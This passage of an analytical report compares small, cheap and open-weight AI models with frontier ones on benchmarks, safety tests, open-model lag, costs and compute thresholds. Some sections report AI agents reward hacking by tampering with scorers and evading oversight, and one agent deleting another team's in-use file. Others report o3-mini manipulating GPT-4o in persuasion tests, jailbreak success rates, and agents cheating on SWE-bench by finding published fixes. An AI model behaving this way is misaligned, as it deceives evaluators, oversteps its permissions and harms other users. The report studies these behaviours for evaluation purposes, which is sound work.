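The eighth developer, Mistral, had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. That score was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's own.

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had reported majority votes as single attempts. However, its standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so the test could only have detected scores inflated by at least about four to six points. Six of the seven developers reported a slightly higher score than Epoch AI measured, and across all seven, reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average. That could easily be chance, but many small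 models differ by only a point or two from the large ones they supposedly match.

The comparison covers only one benchmark and each developer's top model, so it includes none of their smaller models. A company that markets a small model mainly on its GPQA score might tune it harder for that test, and these results can't rule that out.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is more critical of developers' scores, noting that outside testers have documented cases where models did worse than their developers reported, and that unusual prompting methods make comparisons between models unreliable. It also describes accusations that Meta tuned special versions of Llama 4 for a leaderboard and may have trained on test data, which Meta disputes. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest difference in Epoch AI's table, at 2.8 points, but that is only one standard error.

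The same report warns about faulty questions, citing a review of nine benchmarks that found invalid-question rates from 2%, on a set of MMLU mathematics questions, to 42%, on GSM8K, a test of primary-school arithmetic. Stanford HAI's chart labels the measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be faulty, so the 42% probably does not apply to the whole test. If so, reviewers confirmed 21 faulty questions in GSM8K, under 2% of the more than 1,300 in its test set, although there may be others they did not examine.

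None of the nine benchmarks is GPQA, AIME or SWE-bench Verified, so the rates don't carry over to the tests in o3-mini's announcement. Faulty questions generally make it easier to claim that two models match. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and a ten-point lead on the sound questions shrinks to nine points or less overall.

### The same question asked differently

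New or altered questions test models better than old ones, particularly since Zhu's contamination audit cast doubt on six well-known benchmarks. Woodward and colleagues' physics model also improved on private problems, but the distilled models that Tan, Zhao and colleagues tested lost more accuracy on reworded questions than their teacher model did.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, compared ten models on legal contracts. The model reads a contract and decides whether it supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement. For 30 contracts, the researchers picked one target statement and asked about it in four ways:

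- The model sees and judges only the target.
- It sees 17 statements but judges only the target.
- It judges all 17, with the target first.
- It judges all 17, with the target last.

The correct answer stays the same throughout. Each model answered each version three times, giving 12 answers per target. The table pairs cheaper or smaller models with larger or more expensive ones from the same developer. The middle column shows how many of about 90 answers changed when the target moved from first to last.

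| Models | Answers changed by order | Targets with all 12 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna / GPT-6 Astra | 11 / 3 | 22 / 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 / 3 | 19 / 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 / 3 | 21 / 22 |
| Qwen3.5 4B / Qwen3.5 9B | 14 / 12 | 17 / 18 |

In all four pairs, the order affected the cheaper or smaller model more. Haiku lost 11 points of accuracy, with a 95% interval from 1 to 23. But the other wording changes showed no such pattern. For example, when the other statements became visible, Qwen's 9B model changed 15 answers and its 4B model changed nine. The table gives reason to test small models on reworded requests, but it doesn't prove that they are more fragile, because there were only 30 targets and the paired models often came from different generations.

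Luna had a higher average accuracy than Astra, 81.9% to 76.4%. Astra gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on six targets, while Luna did so on three. Haiku had the same average as Luna but got every answer right on three fewer targets. Two models with equal scores can thus differ in how much a customer can rely on a given answer.

Some of this variation occurs even when the wording is identical. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 Terra the same request 12 times for each of the 30 targets, and its answer changed at least once on six of them. They also found that majority voting brought only small, uncertain gains because the model kept repeating many of its errors.

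### Small agents on longer tasks

A small model that matches a large one on exam questions may still fall behind on work that takes many steps. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, acting as agents. The researchers collected 753 web research and coding tasks and had three experts estimate how long each would take a person. The estimates ranged from a few seconds to an hour.

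On the easiest tasks, the 4B agent achieved about 90% of the 32B agent's score. On the hardest, it achieved about 21%. The number of tasks behind each percentage can be worked out from the published scores:

| Tasks | 32B agent solved | 4B agent solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, up to 6 seconds | 70 of 80 | 61 of 80 | 87% |
| Research, 12.5 to 60 minutes | 4 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 25% |
| Coding, up to 6 seconds | 76 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 92% |
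| Coding, 12.5 to 60 minutes | 18 of 79 | 3 of 79 | 17% |

The coding result is strong evidence that the gap widens on longer tasks. The research result is weak evidence because it compares one solved task with four, and the gap in percentage points was slightly smaller on long research tasks than on short ones. Both agents failed most of the long tasks, so the 32B model was not a dependable alternative.

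Compounding errors would produce this pattern. If a small model is 98% as likely as a large one to get each step right, it is 90% as likely to complete five steps without a mistake, but only 20% as likely to complete 80. A small model can therefore score almost as well as a large one on a benchmark of short questions and still succeed far less often on long tasks. Alazraki and colleagues cite earlier work on synthetic tasks which found that errors also build up because a model's own mistakes become part of its input.

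The larger agent didn't finish hard tasks in fewer tokens, and its tokens cost seven times as much. If both agents used the same number of tokens on the hardest coding tasks, the 4B agent cost slightly less per correct answer, even though it solved only a sixth as many tasks. That saving would help only a customer who could recognise the few correct answers and had another way to do the remaining tasks.

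Alazraki and colleagues propose a routing method in which each of four agents writes a short plan for the task, all four grade the plans, and the system picks the plan with the best balance of expected quality and cost. This cut use of the 32B agent by 52% and total cost by 35%, while solving about three percentage points more tasks than the 32B agent alone. Routers that used only the task description either saved little or lost accuracy. Running the agents in turn until a checker accepted an answer did badly on the hardest coding tasks, solving 10% of them and costing 70% more than the large agent.

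These Qwen models date from 2025, and newer cheap models may hold up better. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matched its GPT-6.2 Astra on the programming tasks of FrontierCode 2.0. But Sol is a mid-priced model, and we can't tell from the average whether the two did equally well on the longest tasks.

### Why o3-mini went through the same safety tests as o1

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated the dangerous capabilities of its models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and could release a model only if it was at medium or below after safety training. OpenAI rated o3-mini medium overall. The model was rated medium for persuasion, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for model autonomy, and low for cybersecurity. O3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach medium on autonomy, a level the larger o1 had not reached. The model stayed below high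 because it did poorly on tests resembling real machine-learning research.

These ratings depend on what a model can do, regardless of its parameter count, and on some tests the small model scored highest. In one game, a model plays a con artist and tries to talk GPT-4o into handing over money. A version of o3-mini without the usual safety training received a payment in 79% of games, more than any other model tested. It was also the best at tricking GPT-4o into saying a secret word, succeeding 73% of the time.

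OpenAI rated o3-mini medium risk for weapons. Weak factual recall might make a small model less useful to someone planning an attack, but search can supply missing facts. A cheap model also reaches more people. OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users access to o3-mini, so a flaw in it could affect more people than the same flaw in o1.

OpenAI used the same approach to safety testing for o3-mini as for o1. The two models were close overall, but differed on individual tests:

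| Test | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in a public jailbreaking contest (lower is better) | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Correct answers to ambiguous questions in a test of social bias | 96% | 82% |
| Keeps a maths answer secret, as the system instructions require | 95% | 88% |
| Keeps a phrase secret, as the system instructions require, when a developer message tries to extract it | 70% | 100% |

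Outside testers who compared answers to harmful requests, without knowing which model had written them, rated o3-mini and o1 about equally safe. But contestants trying to get past the models' safeguards succeeded nearly twice as often with o3-mini as with o1. Models that match in mathematics, or on one safety test, can therefore still differ on another safety test.

OpenAI assessed o3 and o4-mini in one system card three months later, under a revised framework. Neither model reached the high threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

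Open-weight models need this kind of testing even more, because anyone who runs one can remove the developer's filters and retrain it. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the safety company Gray Swan, told reporters that anyone hosting such a model needs to know it has "reasonable alignment built in", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Does a smaller model cheat more?

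Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent might tamper with the scorer or cross a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using.

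OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. With 25 independent scenarios, the standard error is at most about 10 percentage points for Flash and 5 for Neon, so the difference between the two Google models is real. The difference between Astra and Fable may be due to chance.

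The results from the Google models do not establish that small models cheat more. Flash is a cheap tier, but Google has not published the size of either Flash or Neon. The two also belong to different generations, and Google may have changed the training data, the rewards or the safety training between them. Any of these changes could explain the drop. To isolate the effect of size, a tester would need models from one generation that had the same training and differed only in parameter count.

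*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* comes closer to that design. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, then tested them on tasks where it did serious harm. The cheating generalised more in the larger model. The comparison covers only one pair of models, on artificial tasks of similar structure. It also counts only successful cheating, which takes some skill, so a small model may try as often and fail. Even so, o4-mini cheated successfully without this training on more than half of the tasks that involved both serious harm and evading oversight, as did Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

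Controlled comparisons are still scarce. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact in frontier systems, where controlled study is impractical. They converted a set of classic reinforcement-learning safety puzzles into text to test frontier and mid-sized language models on the same tasks.

Cheating rates also depend a lot on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the next lowest rate on CheatBench is 39%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, yet TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*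 reports that OpenAI took the first four places on Gray Swan's test, though the model versions may differ. A CheatBench researcher told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating.

### Testing with more money than users have

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) that testing expensive models helps people prepare for cheap ones. He notes that reasoning models do better when more money is spent on each question, so finding out what the best ones can do is getting expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the price of any given level of performance falls quickly, so many people will soon be able to afford what evaluators can now reach only at great expense. If nobody pays for the expensive tests, the effects of cheap access may come as a surprise.

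The warning time follows from the price trend:

years of warning = log(evaluator's budget / user's budget) / log(yearly fall in cost)

An evaluator who spends 100 times as much per task as an ordinary user gets about 22 months of warning if costs fall 13-fold a year, and 33 months if they fall 5.3-fold. To get one year of warning, the evaluator has to spend 13 times as much as the user at the faster rate and about five times as much at the slower one.

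Cottier acknowledges that estimates of the price trend vary widely and that it may not continue at this pace. The price records also track benchmark scores, and a cheap model with the same score as a large one may lack its knowledge of rare facts or its ability to finish long tasks. An expensive test could then give warning of a capability that cheap models will take much longer to reach than the formula suggests.

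A large budget can also produce successes that users can't use. If an evaluator counts a task as solved when any of 100 attempts succeeds, an ordinary user can get the same benefit only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy for code with thorough tests but hard for a laboratory protocol. The problem doesn't arise when the evaluator spends the budget on one long attempt.

On a fixed budget, spending more per task means running fewer tasks. With $10,000, an evaluator can afford 100 attempts at $100 each, which gives a standard error of five percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time. At $1 each, the same money pays for 10,000 attempts and reduces the error to half a point, if there are enough different tasks. A reasonable compromise is to run many tasks at a low budget and a random subset at several higher budgets, to see whether the score is still rising as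 the budget grows.

These objections don't justify testing only at the budgets people have now. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because longer runs or better scaffolds might bring out more. But an expensive test of a large model can only give warning of capabilities, not of whether a later small model will cheat or resist jailbreaks, which depends on how its developer trains it. The small model will still need its own safety tests when it arrives, and they should be fairly cheap to run by then.

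### What a report on a small model should state

A reader who wants to know whether a small model can replace a large one needs more than two percentages. O3-mini's launch documents supplied some of the necessary details:

| Detail | What OpenAI published for o3-mini |
|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Given for most results |
| Tokens per answer | Not given |
| Cost per task | Not given, only prices per token |
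| Scaffold and tools | Given for SWE-bench scores of 39% and 61%, but not for 49.3% |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for system-card tests, without the error from the choice of questions |

The token count matters most because anyone who has it can calculate the cost at current prices and estimate the delay. A report that compares two models should also give the number of questions that only one of them got right. A developer could publish that without revealing anything about how it built the model.

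Evaluators should also read the transcripts of agents' successful runs, because a small model may match a large one on a coding test by finding the published fix online, which doesn't show that it can code as well. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool that searches its past transcripts from SWE-bench Verified and other tests for agents that cheated by using information they were not supposed to have. People confirmed each case, though CAISI warns that the tool may have missed some. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI urges other evaluators to search for cheating too.

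The contract study by Zhang and colleagues is a good example to follow in several respects. They fixed the prompts and scoring rules before running each model, counted unusable answers as wrong, and reported cost and response time alongside accuracy. To calculate uncertainty, they resampled whole contracts to avoid treating repeated questions about one contract as independent evidence.

A single sentence can report all this for one GPQA result. For o3-mini, with an invented token count, it might read: "At high effort, without tools and with one attempt per question, o3-mini answered 77.0% of 198 questions correctly (95% interval 71% to 83%), using an average of 20,000 output tokens, or 8.8 cents, per question."

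## Lag studies: how soon cheap and open models reach an earlier frontier

Cheap, open-weight or locally run models usually take months to match a score first reached by the best model. This frontier lag gives a rough estimate of when a new capability will spread beyond the few companies that can build it first, and so of how long regulators and security teams have to prepare.

### How to measure the lag

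Researchers choose a score, find the first model of any kind to reach it, and find the first cheap or open model to do so. In July 2025, for example, LG's open-weight EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. The first model to score at least that much in Epoch AI's data was OpenAI's o1, with 75% in December 2024, so the lag at that score was just over seven months.

One score may be a fluke, so most studies average the lag over many scores. The result depends on how they treat scores that no open model has reached yet. Suppose open models took four months to match each of five scores and still haven't matched another five after ten months. Counting only the matched scores gives an average lag of four months, although the true average must be at least seven.

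*How far behind are open models?* dates each gap to when an open model closes it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed one threshold about ten months after a closed model had, so the study counted a ten-month gap, even though K2.5 was less far behind overall. Because the study counts gaps only once they close, it misses long ones that are still under way.

Epoch AI instead calculates the lag for each day. It takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. Between open releases, the lag grows by one day every day. If a new open model comes out every six months and is always four months behind when released, the average lag is seven months (4 + 6/2).

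### Models that run on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best open-weight models that fit on a single RTX 5090, an Nvidia gaming card that cost under $2,500. It fitted a trend line to each group's top scores and measured the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
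| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

The lag is longer on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. This fits Epoch AI's warning that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and so may be further behind in everyday use than their test scores suggest.

The local models were catching up on LMArena, gaining 125 points a year while the best models gained 80. In August 2025, the best local model was 79 points behind GPT-5. The gap is unlikely to keep shrinking at that rate, which would close it in under two years, because a developer who finds a better way to train a small model can usually apply it to a large one too.

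The card's memory has to hold the model's parameters, which Epoch AI assumed a user would compress to about half a byte each, and the stored record of the text so far. With 8,000 tokens of text, the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters. But Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would more than double the memory needed for the text. By the same arithmetic, the limit then drops to about 25 billion parameters, which rules out EXAONE 4.0 32B. Of the models that still fit, Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus scored highest on GPQA, at 68.9%. Compression may also lower the scores, as it seems to have done for some of the commercial services that Gao and colleagues tested.

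Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists no newer study of consumer graphics cards up to the end of October 2026, but Epoch's other data allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, which is just small enough to run on such a card. When Alibaba released it in February 2026, it scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, released about ten months earlier, scored 147.3. This is only one model, and the hosted version may be better than the downloadable one, but the comparison suggests that the lag was still under a year.

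### Open models of any size

Many of the best open-weight models are too large for a gaming card, so their lag behind closed models matters mainly to people who can rent or buy servers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag on the ECI at three months. By May 2026, the average for the year so far was four months. For that figure, an open model counts as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better, so noisy scores make the lag look shorter. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag is six months.

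Government testers have found similar or longer lags. CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, probably the most capable open-weight one when it came out in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. The overall result hides large differences between tests:

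| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

In mathematics and science, all three models score so close to the maximum that a large gap is impossible. GLM-5.2 did much worse on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

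CAISI keeps PortBench private, so no developer could have trained on it, which may explain part of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* likewise found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. But GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, so training on test data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both PortBench and ExploitBench involve long tasks, and open models may be weakest on those.

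According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

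The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up in this field. The improvement may not have lasted. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Moonshot's newest model significantly below the latest closed ones. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity.

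### Why months and points can disagree

Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3% in Arena (formerly LMArena) scores in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero on an Elo-type scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentages without changing how often each model wins.

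The leads in points can be converted into expected win rates with the Elo formula:

| Date | Closed model's lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 174 points | 73% |
| August 2024 | 7 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | 49 points | 57% |

The gap reopened but remained much smaller than in 2023. If the best models still gain about 80 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found in 2025, a 49-point lead equals about seven months of progress.

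The size of a gap depends on both the lag and how fast the frontier is moving:

gap in points ≈ lag × points gained per year

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A four-month lag equals 4.7 points at the faster rate and 2 points at the slower one. Open models could therefore fall further behind in points without taking any longer to catch up.

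The two measures also change differently when a new model is released. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI score of 151.6. The closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and the best score at the time was GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.7. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap rose from 6.1 points to 7.8, while the lag grew by three days.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier on Artificial Analysis' index, but was still nine points below the leader, Claude Fable 5. The time lag helps a security team estimate when today's best capabilities will be freely available, while a company choosing a model today needs to know the performance gap, preferably on its own tasks.

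### When a capability will cost a hundredth as much

The price trends can be turned into a forecast. If the price of a capability falls at a constant rate, the time until it costs one hundredth of today's price is:

years = ln(100) / yearly fall in natural logarithms

The table uses Roodman and Emberson's 13-fold yearly fall, the 5-fold low end of Gundlach and colleagues' 5- to 10-fold range, and Zhu's log rate of 0.51. The last column assumes that the log rate shrinks by a fifth each year.

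| Yearly fall | Log rate | Years at a constant rate | Years at a shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.56 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 5-fold | 1.61 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 1.7-fold | 0.51 | 9.0 | never |

A task that costs $5 in December 2026 would cost 5 cents by autumn 2028, autumn 2029 or the end of 2035, depending on which of the constant rates applies.

The nine-year figure is a poor guide to when a particular capability will become cheap, because Zhu's index tracks capability-adjusted token prices across the whole market. The other two rates are more relevant because they describe the cheapest way to reach a given score.

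If the price decline slows over time, all three forecasts get longer, and the effect is largest when prices fall slowly to begin with. In the table's last row, the price levels off at about a tenth of today's and never reaches a hundredth.

Roodman and Emberson found that the cost of achieving a given score falls more slowly the longer ago a model first reached it. At their starting rate of 75-fold a year, the cost of a newly reached score would fall to a hundredth in 1.1 years, or in 1.4 years if the rate slows evenly to 4.7-fold over two years. For a score first reached two years ago, the same fall would take about three years from now, even if the rate slows no further. A capability that only the newest model has today may therefore get cheap sooner than the 13-fold average suggests.

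UK AISI's cost figures vary widely between pairs of models. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, cost $15.17. This 2.5-fold difference is close to the 2.4-fold fall that the 13-fold trend predicts for four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5, which is five months older, cost $12.50, a 45-fold difference. But the tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones, and V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.5 on the long network attack.

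### The "meek models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the best ones, however much the leaders spend. The argument rests on diminishing returns to training compute. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls with the compute *C* used in training:

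loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the loss above 1.7, so it lowers the loss by less than the doubling before.

The model compares two developers who both start with $1,000 of compute. Better hardware makes each dollar go 1.4 times as far each year, and better algorithms multiply that by 2.8, so the developer with the fixed budget still gains almost fourfold a year in effective compute. The leader gets the same improvements and also spends about 3.6 times as much money each year. The formula then gives these gaps:

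| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | about 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even as the leader's compute advantage grows very large. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years.

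People who only want to run a model catch up with the frontier faster than those who train one. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times larger. When developers scale model size and training data together in the usual way, training that larger model takes about 100 times as much compute. The user still depends on someone else to train it, so they can match the best existing model but not surpass it.

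The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the leaders on MMLU-Pro. When they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen, and they called the data inconclusive. They also acknowledge that their theoretical model assumes training on a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning lets models learn things not in that text, so returns may diminish differently.

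### Where the leaders keep their lead

A year later, the same MIT group qualified the argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure that has a maximum, provided that more compute never lowers the score. MMLU-Pro is scored from 0 to 100%, so models' scores on it should converge even if cheap models are not becoming equally useful.

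On a measure without a maximum, the leader can stay ahead forever if performance grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which grows extremely slowly. If performance grows more slowly than that, the gap closes.

The length of task that a model can complete has no maximum. If a model makes an error on a share ε of steps, the longest task that it finishes with probability *q* has about −ln(q) / ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length. The table applies this to two invented models, with the cheap one listed first in each cell:

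| | Errors per step | Ten-step tasks solved | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% / 0.5% | 82% / 95% | 34 / 138 steps |
| Later | 0.2% / 0.01% | 98% / 99.9% | 346 / 6,931 steps |

The gap on ten-step tasks shrinks from 13 points to 2, while the gap in task length grows from about 100 steps to 6,600. People who use the models for short tasks would soon see no reason to pay for the better one, though it would be the only option for a 5,000-step project.

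The two positions are therefore compatible. A cheap model will later easily manage a 138-step task that only the leading model can manage now, but by then the leading model will be able to do tasks that nobody attempts today. It is much safer to forecast that a *given* capability will become cheap than that cheap models will be as good as the best ones.

Competition can also preserve the value of a lead. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so more compute is useless for that purpose. But when two chess programs play each other, even a slightly stronger one can have an edge. Similarly, in cybersecurity, a cheap model may be enough to break into an unprotected system, but the outcome against a well-defended one depends on how good the defender's model is.

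### Rules triggered by training compute

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Gundlach and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States focused on models above 10^26 operations and the European Union on those above 10^25. The American figure came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure that September in SB 53. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. It also lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold.

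Such thresholds are easy to apply before a model is finished, but they become less useful as training gets more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need only 10^25 in about 15 months. Epoch AI's compute estimates, some of which it labels speculative, already include striking cases:

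| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-4 but misses Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model that anyone can download. A threshold of 10^26 covers Grok 4 but misses GPT-5, which scored higher.

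The best models can also fall below the American threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell which models a compute threshold covers unless developers have to disclose how much compute they used.

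Lowering the threshold would help only for a while, because it would have to fall sixfold every year to keep covering the same level of capability. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would become about 5 × 10^23, below Epoch AI's estimate for gpt-oss-20b. The rule would then cover many small developers whose models pose little risk.

Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, but the model has to exist first. Open-weight models have to be tested before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards on ten attack-development tasks, the model refused none of them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far.

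The lag gives defenders a limited period when only closed models, whose developers can monitor use and ban accounts, have a dangerous capability. That period has already ended for some attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, it would reach $10 in under two years.

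### What could slow the spread

Chip controls can delay developers of open models, many of whom are Chinese. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such computing power.

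If Moonshot were the only developer of open models, and each release were still four months behind the frontier on arrival, lengthening the gap between releases from six months to twelve would raise the average lag from seven months to ten. The actual increase could be smaller, because other developers would release models in between, or larger, if each model also arrived further behind.

Fogelson and colleagues expect chip controls only to delay capabilities that have a natural maximum, as long as the restricted country's hardware and algorithms keep improving. For open-ended capabilities, the controls could preserve a lasting gap. The controls also have to be enforced. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia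 recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

Closed developers can also make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking customers who seem to be collecting training data. This could hurt small models in particular, since they have often learned better from a strong teacher than by reinforcement learning alone. Open-weight teachers such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b would still be available, but developers who relied on them would have to wait for a strong open model before they could teach a small one a new skill. The open model's lag would then add to the small model's own.

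Leading companies may also keep better algorithms secret. Fogelson and colleagues note that this would slow the improvement of cheap models but not stop it, unless shared progress ended altogether.

Higher memory prices mainly affect people who run models on their own devices. In December 2026, Android Authority reported a forecast by the market researcher IDC that the average smartphone would cost about 29% more in 2026 and that shipments of both phones and PCs would fall by about 14%. IDC expected AI orders to take around half of the available memory capacity. Smaller models can offset some of this. Xiao and colleagues found that capability density doubles every 3.5 months. If that continues, a doubling in the price of memory would delay a given level of reasoning on a home computer by only about 3.5 months. Factual knowledge has hardly become more compact, so the delay there would last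 until memory got cheaper again.
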